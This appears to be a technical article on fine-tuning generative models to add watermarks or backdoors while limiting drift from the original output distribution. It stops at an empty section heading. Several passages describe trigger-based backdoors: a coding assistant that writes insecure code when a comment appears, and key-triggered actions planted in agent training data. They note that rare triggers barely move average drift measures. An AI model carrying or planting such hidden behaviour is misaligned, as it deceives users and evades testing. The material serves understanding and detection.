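# Distribution-preserving fine-tuning for watermarks and backdoors in generative models

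## Background: generative models, hidden marks and what it means to preserve a distribution

Distribution-preserving fine-tuning adds a hidden feature to a generative model, a program that produces images or text on request, while keeping the rest of the model's behaviour close to what it was. The feature may be a watermark, which is a faint signal in the outputs that a detector can find, or a backdoor, which is a secret response that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. Training continues with an objective that rewards the hidden feature and penalises departures from a frozen copy of the original model. Owners can use the technique to trace what their models produce and to recognise copies, while attackers can use it to plant behaviour that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal.

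### Models as probability distributions

A generative model given the same prompt twice will usually produce two different outputs, because it draws each one at random with probabilities set by training. We write p(x | c) for the probability that the model produces output x for prompt c. The probabilities for all possible outputs make up the model's output distribution for that prompt. Fine-tuning changes these probabilities, and the difference between the output distributions of the fine-tuned and original models is called the drift.

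A language model's probabilities are easy to read off. The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a map from the text so far to a probability for every possible next token. A decoding program picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "The" has probability 0.2 as an opening and "cat" has probability 0.05 after it, the text begins "The cat" one time in a hundred. Decoding happens outside the model, so whoever runs the model controls how tokens are picked.

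Diffusion models, which produce images, take a longer route. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, train a network to undo noise. They take a clean example z_0 and mix it with random Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step t runs from 1 to T, which was 1,000 in their experiments. Where ᾱ_t is 0.25, for instance, the clean example has weight 0.5 and the noise 0.87. The network receives z_t and t and predicts ε, and training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise. Generation runs the other way. It starts from pure noise and repeats

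z_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (z_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(z_t, t)) + σ_t · n

where ε_θ is the network's prediction, α_t is the one-step factor (multiplying α_1 to α_t gives ᾱ_t), and σ_t · n is a small dose of fresh noise, which the last step omits.

Ho and colleagues applied this procedure to pixels, while Stable Diffusion, an open image model, applies it to a latent, a compressed version of the image. Its denoising network is a U-Net that also takes the text prompt as input, and a separate decoder turns the finished latent into an image. No simple formula gives the probability of a finished image, so researchers study drift in these models through noise predictions or large collections of samples.

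### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning continues training a model's weights, the numbers that define it, on new data or with a new objective. Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation and memory. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) instead freezes each weight matrix W_0 and trains a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one, so that a layer computes W_0x + BAx. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4, training then adjusts 8,000 numbers instead of a million. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

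In LoRA, B starts at zero, so the drift is zero before the first training step. After training, the owner can add BA into W_0 and publish the sum, which leaves users no separate component to detach. Training few parameters does not by itself keep the drift small, because a rank-4 correction can grow as large as the training objective makes it.

### Why owners put marks into the weights

The simplest way to watermark a generated image is to have a separate program add the mark afterwards. This works as long as the owner runs the model and releases only the images. Once the weights are public, users can skip that program. Stable Diffusion's published code included such a step, and *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that it can be removed by commenting out a single line. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran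 and colleagues, 2026) sorts image watermarks into three types: post-hoc methods alter a finished image, out-of-model methods alter the sampling process, and in-model methods alter the weights. A user who can edit the generation code can disable post-hoc and out-of-model methods without changing the model.

Many text watermarks use a secret key to influence the choice of tokens during decoding. Gu and colleagues note that the user of an open model can avoid such a watermark by decoding in the ordinary way. *OpenMarkX* (Xue, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains the signal into the weights before release, so that standard decoding produces marked text. *OpenStamp* (2026) builds the mark into the unembedding layer, the last layer of a language model, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token.

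Which weights carry the mark also matters. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned the image decoder. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argued in *AquaLoRA* that a user can swap in a clean decoder from elsewhere and get almost the same picture, so they put their mark in the U-Net, which holds what makes a customised model worth copying. Placing a mark there does not guarantee that it will last. Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary text can remove a watermark that a language model has learned.

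The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes a mark that comes from fine-tuning as "an intrinsic characteristic of the model's output distribution". Unlike a program that stamps a mark on finished outputs, fine-tuning changes the generator itself, so the owner has to consider what else has changed besides the addition of the mark.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and backdoors

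An always-on watermark is a hidden signal meant to be present in every output of the model. For example, Stable Signature (Fernandez et al.) is designed to put the same 48-bit string in every image. To check an image, the owner needs only the image and the key, the secret used to embed or detect the mark.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when a trigger, a secret input pattern, is present. Suppose an owner trains a language model to answer one nonsense phrase with one fixed sentence. If a competitor's service gives that sentence in reply to that phrase, the owner has evidence that the service runs a copy of the model. A triggered response planted for this purpose is a fingerprint. An attacker could use the same mechanism to plant a malicious backdoor, such as one that makes a coding assistant write insecure code whenever a certain comment appears in a file. The training procedure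 may be identical in the two cases, but they differ in who planted the behaviour and what it does. Xue and colleagues also mention ActHook, which plants key-triggered actions in the records used to train agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps.

### Measuring drift, detection and quality

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. If the original model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the TV is 0.1. In *SimpleMark*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interpret TV as the greatest advantage any observer can have in telling which distribution a single sample came from. If the two distributions are equally likely beforehand and the TV is 0.1, the best observer guesses right 55% of the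 time.

KL divergence is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outputs x drawn from P, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For text, Kim and colleagues describe it as the extra log-loss from scoring the watermarked model's text with the original model. In the three-token example, it is about 0.021 nats with the fine-tuned model as P. Even a drift this small, if repeated at every step, adds up to about 4 nats over a text of 200 tokens.

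The direction of a KL divergence matters. If the fine-tuned model never produces a token to which the original gave a probability of 1%, and scales up the other probabilities to fill the gap, its divergence from the original is about 0.01 nats. The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the original sometimes produces a token that the fine-tuned model never produces.

For a watermark that carries a message, bit accuracy is the share of bits that the detector recovers correctly, so 44 correct bits out of 48 is 91.7%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a detector needs a threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false positive rate (FPR) is the share of marked outputs detected when the false alarm rate is held at a stated level. Fernandez and colleagues require 41 of 48 bits to match for an FPR below one in a million. This calculation assumes that the bits read from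 an unmarked image are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Their raw extractor produced correlated and biased bits, so they had to add a correction.

A detector's FPR can matter more than its TPR. Xue and colleagues report a TPR of 0.92 at an FPR of 1%, which may be good enough for checking a handful of suspect texts. But Fernandez and colleagues point out, about an earlier detector, that an FPR of 1% would mean around ten million false alarms a day on a platform that receives a billion images daily.

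FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares whole collections of images. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced it. An image-recognition network turns each image into a list of features, and the calculation fits a Gaussian to each collection, with mean μ and covariance Σ:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^{1/2} Σ_g Σ_r^{1/2})^{1/2})

The subscripts stand for reference and generated images, and a lower FID means the two sets have more similar feature statistics. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, means of 0 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 and 3 give an FID of 5.

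DreamSim compares two images at a time and gives identical images a score of 0. To build it, Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023, *DreamSim*) collected about 20,000 triplets of images on which people agreed unanimously which of two variants was closer to a reference. They then tuned a set of vision networks so that the distance between image embeddings (the networks' numerical summaries) matched those judgements, and reached 96.16% agreement. In tests by Feng and colleagues, images with Stable Signature's mark averaged 0.018 from their unmarked counterparts, and images with AquaLoRA's mark averaged 0.201. Readers cannot tell from a single score what changed in an image. Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, criticise DreamSim and similar measures for merging colour, pose, background and other aspects into one score.

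### Three meanings of "preserving the distribution"

In the strictest sense, a changed model preserves the distribution if it produces every output with exactly the original probability. Even this requirement has a loose and a strict version. *TextSeal* (2026) uses the loose one, counting a text watermark as distortion-free if each token keeps its original probability on average over the random seed. This can guarantee little. For example, if one key makes a coin always land heads, another makes it always land tails, and the key is chosen at random, the coin is fair on average. But anyone who watches a few tosses under one key will notice that the coin keeps landing on the same side.

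A watermarking scheme can preserve a model's distribution on average over keys without preserving it under each key. In one scheme that Gu and colleagues describe, the key and the preceding few tokens determine a random-looking score for every candidate token, and a formula selects a token using these scores and the model's probabilities. Averaged over random scores, each token is selected with the probability the model gives it. With the key fixed, however, the same context always yields the same token, and the text can become repetitive. Kim and colleagues therefore ask for a guarantee under each individual key, and they prove that a scheme that exactly preserves the distribution under each key cannot carry even one bit of message. The per-key standard applies to weights released with one key built in, since there are no other keys to average over.

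A weaker meaning is that the drift, in TV or KL divergence, is small on average over the prompts people normally use. The second part of the training objective is roughly meant to achieve this. This definition doesn't specify which prompts count as normal. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, even a total change of behaviour on that prompt adds at most a millionth to the average TV.

The weakest sense of preserving a distribution is leaving scores on quality measures unchanged. In watermarking papers, FID usually compares a model's images with photographs, so two models can have the same score and still differ considerably from each other. Feng and colleagues measured an FID of 24.26 for unmarked Stable Diffusion and 24.88 with their watermark. In the same comparison, two post-hoc watermarks lowered FID to 23.84 and 23.26, although they altered every image.

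FID does not reliably measure even image quality. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) found that giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 more denoising steps improved its images according to ImageReward, which scores individual images, but made FID worse. Two-thirds of the increase in FID came from a single direction in feature space, which they associate with simpler compositions. They conclude that matching or lowering FID is not enough to show that a method preserves quality.

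A DreamSim score can be above zero even when a model's distribution has not drifted. Researchers typically use DreamSim to compare one image from the original model with one from the modified model, generated from the same prompt and starting noise. But two images from the original model would also differ if their starting noise were different. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (2026) defines distortion between distributions because comparing single outputs mixes the effect of the mark with the randomness of sampling. Tree-Ring, which watermarks images by changing the starting noise, scored 0.301 in tests by Feng and colleagues, and it is hard to say how much of that is drift.

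Researchers often report unchanged quality scores and describe the distribution as unchanged. Some are more careful. Fernandez and colleagues say only that FID is "not affected", and Rebuffi and colleagues argue from FID increases of 0.18 and 0.76 only that visual quality stays high. Feng and colleagues make a stronger claim of "minimal impacts on model distribution", which they support with FID, DreamSim and a derivation of their training loss. The target in that derivation is the original distribution shifted by a fixed watermark offset, so even perfect training would produce a distribution different from the original.

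## Training against samples from the original model

To add one behaviour to a model and change little else, developers usually minimise a sum of two losses:

L(θ) = L_add(θ) + λ · L_keep(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. L_add is low when the model shows the new behaviour, such as a readable watermark, and L_keep is low when the model stays close to an anchor. The number λ sets how much L_keep counts. Unless one set of weights minimises both losses, the owner has to give up some of the new behaviour to reduce drift from the anchor.

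The anchor can be a set of outputs from the original model, that model's internal predictions, or its weights, and each of these preserves something different.

### DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss

The best-known version of L_keep comes from personalisation, or teaching an image model to draw one particular subject. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned Imagen, a Google image model, and Stable Diffusion on three to five photographs of a subject. For a pet dog, the training prompt was "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token that becomes the dog's name.

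Without a second loss, the models gradually became less able to generate other members of the class, so the prompt "a dog" increasingly produced the dog in the photographs. Ruiz and colleagues call this language drift, after a similar problem in language models. The models also tended to repeat the poses and viewpoints of the few training photographs.

Their remedy was to have the frozen original model generate about 1,000 images for the plain prompt "a dog", each from fresh random noise, and to train on these alongside the photographs. In the notation of the previous section, the objective is

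L = E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c_V)‖² + λ · E‖ε′ − ε_θ(z′_t, t, c_class)‖²

where z_t is a noised photograph with the prompt "a [V] dog", and z′_t is a noised generated image with the prompt "a dog". (Ruiz and colleagues wrote it for a network that predicts the clean image instead of the noise, with a weight for each step.) Both terms are the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model. The original model enters the second one only through the images it supplied. Ruiz and colleagues found that λ = 1 and about 1,000 training steps worked well.

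They tested the second term by fine-tuning Imagen on 15 subjects with and without it. To measure language drift, they generated random members of the class and scored their similarity to photographs of the specific subject, so a lower score is better. The term reduced this score from 0.664 to 0.493. Without the term, images meant to show the subject scored 0.712, only slightly higher than the random class members, which suggests that "a dog" had come close to meaning "this dog". With the term, diversity among images of the subject rose slightly, from 0.371 to 0.391, and their similarity to the subject fell from 0.712 to 0.684. The comparison has no score for unmodified Imagen, so it shows that the term reduced the drift but not how much remained.

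Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2024) report less favorable results for prior preservation in *Direct Consistency Optimization for Robust Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. In their tests on Stable Diffusion XL, it made the model follow prompts better but reduced likeness to the subject, and the results seemed to lie on much the same trade-off curve as without it. They add that training on the generated images often shifts the model away from the original.

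Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2024), in *An Improved Method for Personalizing Diffusion Models*, report that generating 1,000 images from the original model can also take longer than the fine-tuning itself. On some datasets, they also found that pictures of ordinary class members became blurrier and less realistic, even though the loss was meant to preserve their quality.

Replay is also limited by how much of the original distribution the samples cover. In *Preserve and Personalize*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) trained a small diffusion model on five clusters of points and then taught it a sixth. Replaying samples from one old cluster partly preserved that cluster but not the other four. They also prove that fine-tuning on such a mixture of replayed and new data moves the model away from its original distribution, assuming that training continues until the model reproduces the mixture. A short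 fine-tuning run may not reach that point. The theorem is also mainly a reason not to replay samples from a narrow set of prompts, and an owner adding a watermark can use thousands of prompts instead of one.

### Sample replay and prediction matching

DreamBooth's second term is an example of sample replay, which trains on the original model's outputs with the ordinary loss. Prediction matching instead runs the frozen model during training and penalises any difference between its prediction and the new model's:

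L_match = E‖ε_0(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε_0 is the frozen model's noise prediction. The formula looks almost the same as replay, with ε_0 in place of the actual noise ε. To see what this changes, suppose the replayed images come from some distribution q. Many combinations of image and noise can produce the same noisy input z_t, and the best possible prediction is the average noise over all of them, which we write as ε_q. The replay loss then splits into two parts:

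E‖ε − ε_θ‖² = E‖ε_q − ε_θ‖² + a constant

Training cannot change the constant, which is the error from not knowing which combination occurred. Replay therefore also trains the model to match a target, the ideal predictor for whatever images are replayed. In prediction matching, the target is the original model's predictor, and the images only determine the inputs on which the two models are compared.

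Training on L_keep alone, without L_add, shows the difference between prediction matching and replay. Under prediction matching, the model doesn't change, because the loss starts at zero and cannot go lower. Under replay, the model moves towards the replay distribution q, so if q differs from the original model's distribution, the preservation term itself causes drift. A small replay set causes a milder form of the same problem. The ideal predictor for 1,000 particular images reproduces those images, so training on them for a long time encourages memorisation.

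Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *SingleInsert*, used prediction matching to teach Stable Diffusion 1.5 a new concept from a single picture. They added noise to the picture, gave both the trained model and a frozen copy the plain class prompt (such as "face"), and penalised the squared difference between the two models' estimates of the clean image. This is the loss above multiplied by (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t, so it gives more weight to noisier inputs. The factor is 3 where ᾱ_t is 0.25 and 99 where it is 0.01.

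When Wu and colleagues added this loss to their other two, the share of successful edits on a set of difficult prompts rose from 65.5% to 81%. Likeness to the subject also rose, from 0.600 to 0.761 on a measure restricted to the subject's outline, whereas DreamBooth's term had slightly reduced it. But the ablation didn't test replay in place of matching, so it doesn't show which works better. They also avoided generating class images by making the comparison on the source picture. The drawback is that the comparison covers only noisy versions of that one picture.

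Prediction matching needs an extra pass through the frozen model at every training step, while replay needs only stored samples. A developer can also build the new behaviour into the training target, as AquaLoRA does with its watermark offset.

### Guided samples are not the model's own distribution

The difference between the two losses would matter less if replayed images followed the distribution that the network had learned for each prompt. They usually don't, because most image generators use classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train a diffusion model both with and without prompts. At each step of generation, the sampling program then combines the two predictions:

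ε_w = ε_∅ + w · (ε_c − ε_∅)

Here ε_c is the prediction with the prompt, ε_∅ is the prediction with an empty prompt, and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1, the result is ε_c. At w = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, guidance multiplies the prompt's effect on the prediction by 7.5. If the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, the guided value is 0.95.

Ho and Salimans compare the effect of guidance to low-temperature sampling, which gives up diversity for quality. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) illustrates this with a toy model in which guidance removes outliers but crowds the samples into the centre of the data. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) likewise describes guidance as trading diversity for closer agreement with the prompt.

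A one-dimensional example shows what this does to replay. Suppose the original model's unguided outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and guided sampling narrows the standard deviation to 0.5. For Gaussian data with standard deviation s, the ideal noise prediction is

ε*(z_t) = √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z_t / (ᾱ_t · s² + 1 − ᾱ_t)

With ᾱ_t = 0.5 and z_t = 1, the original model predicts 0.71. The ideal prediction for the guided samples is 1.13, and replay trains the model towards that value. Prediction matching on the same guided samples keeps the target at 0.71. If a user later generates images from the replayed model with guidance, the guidance sharpens a distribution that training has already sharpened.

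Guidance still affects prediction matching, though less directly. Guided samples rarely include the original model's more unusual images, so the training comparisons rarely cover them either.

Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, show that training on guided images over several rounds can degrade the output. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a set of images, used the fine-tuned model to generate a new set, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on that set, repeating the process for six rounds. At a guidance scale of 7.5, the images became saturated and filled with repetitive patterns, while at 1.0 they became blurry. The best scale was about 2.5 for drawings and handwriting and 1.5 for photographs.

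Developers who use replay train on a single set of samples, so these experiments are better evidence of the direction of the damage than of its size. They also suggest that turning guidance off does not fully solve the problem. Perfect training on unlimited unguided samples would leave the model unchanged, but real samples are finite, and sampling and training both introduce errors that become part of the replay target.

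### Photographs as a substitute

If class images are meant to preserve a model's general ability to depict people, using real photographs as class images seems like an obvious improvement on using generated ones. Ulusan and Kiefer (2025) tried this in *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance in DreamBooth and InstantID*, where they personalised a version of Stable Diffusion XL to make professional portraits. They used two collections of photographs from Flickr, one of portraits and the other of 1,208 pictures of people in suits.

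After only a few training steps, the model could no longer properly generate "a man" or "a woman". Some runs later produced heavily deformed objects, while others overfitted the subject's photographs. A purple tint in the images was an early sign of these problems. Ulusan and Kiefer blame the gap between the photographs and what the model already associated with the class word, including differences in cropping and field of view. A high learning rate made the problems worse.

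The split of the replay loss explains part of this. Photographs from Flickr have their own ideal predictor, so training on them teaches the model a new meaning of "a man", however good the photographs are. But this should produce men who look like Flickr portraits, not deformed objects with a purple tint. The collapse looks more like unstable training, and Ulusan and Kiefer report only example images of it, without measurements. Their result is a good reason not to assume that outside data will preserve the model's original distribution, but it is weak evidence about how much drift such data cause in a stable run.

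With prediction matching, the frozen original model would supply the right targets for the same photographs, but the photographs might still be poor inputs for comparing the two models. If the original model rarely produces anything like a cropped Flickr portrait, agreement on those portraits is weak evidence of agreement on the images it usually makes. This is one reason to prefer the original model's own samples even when they serve only as inputs.

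### A distortion that replay left in place

Even replay on the right samples may miss some changes. In *ReGain*, Bhatnagar, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) personalised one model on real photographs of a subject and another on five images generated by the first. The second model's images had oversaturated colours and too much fine texture. The cause was in the guidance term, ε_c − ε_∅, which was on average 48% larger than in the first model, and larger for 29 of the 30 subjects. For one dog studied in detail, nearly the full effect appeared with the prompt "a photo of a dog", about half with prompts about cats, and little with unrelated prompts.

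Bhatnagar and colleagues then repeated the training for that dog with DreamBooth's prior-preservation loss. On a measure of how far the guidance term exceeded the original model's, where 1 means no excess, the new model scored 8.41, compared with 5.57 for the model trained without the loss. The loss therefore failed to remove the distortion for this subject. The higher score can't be attributed to the loss alone, because the run with it lasted 800 steps and the run without it 500.

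The guidance scale of the training images wasn't the main cause either. Lowering it from 7.5 to 3 reduced the score only from 5.57 to 4.88. These training images were of the subject, not replayed class images, so the experiment doesn't measure how guidance affects replay.

The result is less surprising given that Bhatnagar and colleagues measured the excess on noised pictures of the subject, using the prompt that names the subject for the new model. L_add applies to exactly those inputs, while the replay loss applies to pictures of other dogs with the class prompt. The test therefore doesn't show whether replay repaired the model's behavior on the class prompt.

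There is also a more general problem. Prior preservation trains only ε_c for the class prompt, while generation also depends on ε_∅. If fine-tuning changes these predictions by e_c and e_∅, the guided prediction changes by

w · e_c − (w − 1) · e_∅

At a guidance scale of w = 7.5, the guided noise prediction is 7.5 ε_c − 6.5 ε_∅, where ε_c is the model's prediction with the prompt and ε_∅ is its prediction with an empty prompt. If fine-tuning changes both predictions equally, the changes mostly cancel, but a change of 0.01 in ε_c alone becomes 0.075 at every step. A developer who wants to preserve guided images should therefore also match the original model's predictions for the empty prompt. This only requires dropping the prompt in some of the training comparisons.

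### Penalties on the weights

Another approach needs no samples at all. The developer anchors the model to its original weights θ_0 and penalises movement away from them:

L2: L_keep = Σ_i (θ_i − θ_0,i)²

L1: L_keep = Σ_i |θ_i − θ_0,i|

The L2 penalty discourages large changes to any single weight, while the L1 penalty tends to leave many weights unchanged. A developer can also train without a penalty and then average the original and fine-tuned weights, using (1 − a) · θ_0 + a · θ with a between 0 and 1. This multiplies the distance from the original weights by a.

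All three limit how far the weights move, but movements of the same size can have very different effects on the outputs. Suppose a tiny model computes 100u + v from two weights u and v. Raising either u by 0.01 or v by 1 changes the output by 1, but the L2 penalty is 10,000 times larger for the change to v. Some movements have no effect, and in many networks, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every output unchanged.

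Kim, Park and Kim derive a guarantee about outputs from an L2 penalty. They assume that the noise prediction is Lipschitz in the weights, meaning it changes by at most a constant times the distance the weights move. From this they argue that the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models is at most another constant times that distance. This bound is informative only if this second constant is small enough, and it has to cover the most sensitive direction among hundreds of millions of weights. They estimate a Lipschitz constant of about 184 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but they choose the strength of the penalty by experiment.

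The penalty seems to help. Added to DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised likeness to the subject from 0.603 to 0.639 and agreement with the prompt from 0.279 to 0.298. With LoRA, likeness improved but agreement with the prompt fell. As Kim, Park and Kim increased the penalty, the new model's noise predictions moved closer to the original's, so small weight changes and small output changes went together in these runs. But the runs were ordinary personalisation, and this pattern gives little protection against a training objective that rewards large output changes from small weight changes, as the loss for a hidden trigger may.

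Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a compromise. It multiplies each squared weight change by that weight's Fisher information F_i, a measure of how strongly the weight affects the model's probabilities. For small changes, and ignoring interactions between weights,

KL(p_0 ‖ p_θ) ≈ ½ · Σ_i F_i · (θ_i − θ_0,i)²

where p_0 and p_θ are the output distributions of the original and new models. In the tiny example, EWC would penalise u much more heavily than v. Kim, Park and Kim consider it impractical for personalisation because estimating F_i takes the original training data. Samples from the original model could stand in for those data, since the Fisher information is an average over the model's own outputs. But then the method needs samples again, and its approximation holds only near the original weights.

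### Forward and reverse KL in language models

A language model gives explicit probabilities, so L_keep can be a KL divergence between the two models. There are two directions, which differ in who writes the text. In forward KL, the original model writes it:

KL(p_0 ‖ p_θ) = E_{x∼p_0} [log p_0(x) − log p_θ(x)]

The first logarithm doesn't depend on θ. Minimising forward KL is therefore the same as training on the original model's text with the ordinary next-token loss, which is sample replay. The divergence also splits into one comparison per token:

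KL(p_0 ‖ p_θ) = E_{x∼p_0} Σ_i KL(p_0(· | x_<i) ‖ p_θ(· | x_<i))

where x_<i is the text before token i. This is prediction matching. At each position the training program compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, where replay uses only the token that the original model happened to pick. For text sampled at the model's own probabilities, the two losses have the same gradient on average, but matching gives a less noisy estimate from the same amount of text.

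Replay and matching are no longer equivalent when the developer samples the text at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens still more likely. For example, if the next-token probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sampling at temperature 0.5 squares and rescales them to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Replay then trains the model towards this sharper distribution, while matching keeps the original probabilities as the target. Guidance has a similar effect in image generation. Text from people or another model also differs in distribution from the original model's text, which matters for fingerprinting methods that mix ordinary text into the training data.

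In reverse KL, the new model writes the text and the original model scores it:

KL(p_θ ‖ p_0) = E_{x∼p_θ} [log p_θ(x) − log p_0(x)]

Reverse KL is much more sensitive than forward KL to added behaviour. Suppose that, for some prompt, the new model gives a certain reply 1% of the time, the original gives it once in a billion times, and the other replies keep their relative frequencies. The forward KL is about 0.01 nats, because the original model almost never writes the reply and the loss reflects only the slightly lower probability of the others. The reverse KL is about 0.15 nats, because the new model does write the reply and the original assigns it a tiny probability. Forward KL is better for preventing the new model from dropping things that the original used to say. Neither direction measures changes on prompts missing from the training set.

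Reverse KL is also harder to use because its samples come from the model being trained. That model changes at every training step, so the developer has to keep generating new text, whereas the text for forward KL can be generated once and stored. The gradient also has to account for how the weights affect which text the model generates.

Lee and colleagues faced the same difficulty with images. They started from an objective that rewards likeness to the reference photographs and subtracts β times the reverse KL, then rewrote it as a loss that needs only those photographs. This loss compares the new model's denoising error on each photograph with the frozen model's error, and it scales down updates as the new model's error falls below the frozen model's. With β at 1,000, their usual setting, the scaling factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 when the new model's error is lower by 0.001, and 0.007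 when it is lower by 0.005. Training therefore nearly stops once the model has improved enough on the photographs, but the loss does not compare the two models on any other images.

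## Why matching the original model limits drift

Prediction matching compares two models one prediction at a time, but generating an image takes dozens or hundreds of predictions, and text takes one per token. Small differences could build up into a large change in the output. For samplers that add noise at every step, this build-up is at most a weighted sum of the differences that the matching loss measures.

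### From one denoising step to the whole image

Suppose the original and fine-tuned models both generate an image for the prompt c. Each starts from pure noise z_T and moves through z_{T−1}, z_{T−2} and so on to z_0. This sequence is called the denoising path, and its probability is the probability of the starting noise times the probability of each step given the point before it. In the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' path probabilities, the starting noise cancels and the steps add up. Averaging over the original model's paths gives

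KL(P_0 ‖ P_θ) = Σ_t E_{z_t∼P_0} KL(p_0(z_{t−1} | z_t, c) ‖ p_θ(z_{t−1} | z_t, c))

where P_0 and P_θ are the path distributions of the original and fine-tuned models.

At each step, the sampler adds Gaussian noise with a fixed variance σ_t² to a mean μ that depends on the network's prediction. The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same variance is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, so

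KL(P_0 ‖ P_θ) = Σ_t E_{z_t∼P_0} ‖μ_0 − μ_θ‖² / (2σ_t²)

For example, if σ_t is 0.1 and the two means differ by 0.02, the step contributes 0.02 nats.

In the sampling formula from the background section, the mean is (1/√α_t) · (z_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε). Both models start the step from the same z_t, which therefore cancels, and only the noise predictions differ:

KL(P_0 ‖ P_θ) = Σ_t w_t · E_{z_t∼P_0} ‖ε_0 − ε_θ‖², with w_t = (1 − α_t)² / (2σ_t² · α_t · (1 − ᾱ_t))

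This is the prediction-matching loss with a particular weight on each step.

Users see only the finished image, not the path that produced it. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same operation to samples from two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them. Discarding the intermediate points of each path is such an operation, so the drift of the final latent is at most the divergence between the paths. *Foundations of Diffusion Models in General State Spaces* (2025) uses the same step to bound the gap between a diffusion model and its training data.

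The sampler of Ho, Jain and Abbeel adds no noise in the last denoising step, so σ_1 is zero and any disagreement at that step makes the sum infinite. The bound then covers z_1, the latent just before the last step. It extends to z_0 if the sampler adds a little noise in the last step.

The bound also requires the two models to share an image decoder. Stable Signature changes only the decoder, so its denoising paths have zero drift even though its images carry a watermark. The bound therefore gives no information about such methods.

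### Why the comparison points should come from the original model

The bound averages disagreement over the points that the original model visits while generating, so disagreement matters more at points it visits often and not at all at points it never reaches. This is the main theoretical reason to match predictions on the original model's own samples rather than on photographs.

In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) used the bound in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with reinforcement learning, training the model on its own outputs as scored by ImageReward. They wanted to penalise KL(p_θ ‖ p_0) for the final image, but no formula gives that quantity, so they penalised the sum over steps, averaged over the new model's paths.

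In a test on the prompt "A green colored rabbit", training without the penalty could produce oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes. With the penalty, both ImageReward and a separate aesthetic score stayed high. This evidence is encouraging but limited, since the scores come from 50 images per model and neither measures drift.

Fan and colleagues also fine-tuned on a fixed set of 20,000 images from the original model. In that experiment, prediction matching corrected the oversaturation better than a form of replay did, but a strong matching penalty considerably lowered the ImageReward score.

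### The same bound for text

For language models, the sum over tokens in the previous section plays the same role. The text is itself the path, so the sum equals the KL divergence exactly, provided the original model generates the preceding text at each position.

Suppose the divergence averages 0.001 nats per token over texts of 200 tokens. The total is 0.2 nats. Pinsker's inequality converts this into a limit on total variation distance:

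TV ≤ √(KL / 2) = √0.1 ≈ 0.32

If the two models are equally likely beforehand, an observer of one text can therefore guess right at most 66% of the time.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, use the same reasoning to limit how much a model's performance can fall:

|change in average score| ≤ B · √(H · k / 2)

Here H is the maximum length, k is the average divergence per token, and B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. With the figures above and each answer scored 0 or 1, accuracy can change by at most 32 percentage points. This limit applies to the prompts over which k is averaged.

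Pinsker's inequality can be nearly exact. In the three-token example from the background section, the KL divergence of 0.021 nats gives a limit of 0.102 on TV, and the true value is 0.1. But the limit grows with the square root of the text's length. At 0.001 nats per token, it reaches 1 after 2,000 tokens and is no longer informative, because TV can never exceed 1. Keeping the limit to 0.05 for 200 tokens would require an average of at most 0.000025 nats per token.

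### How actual training departs from the theorem

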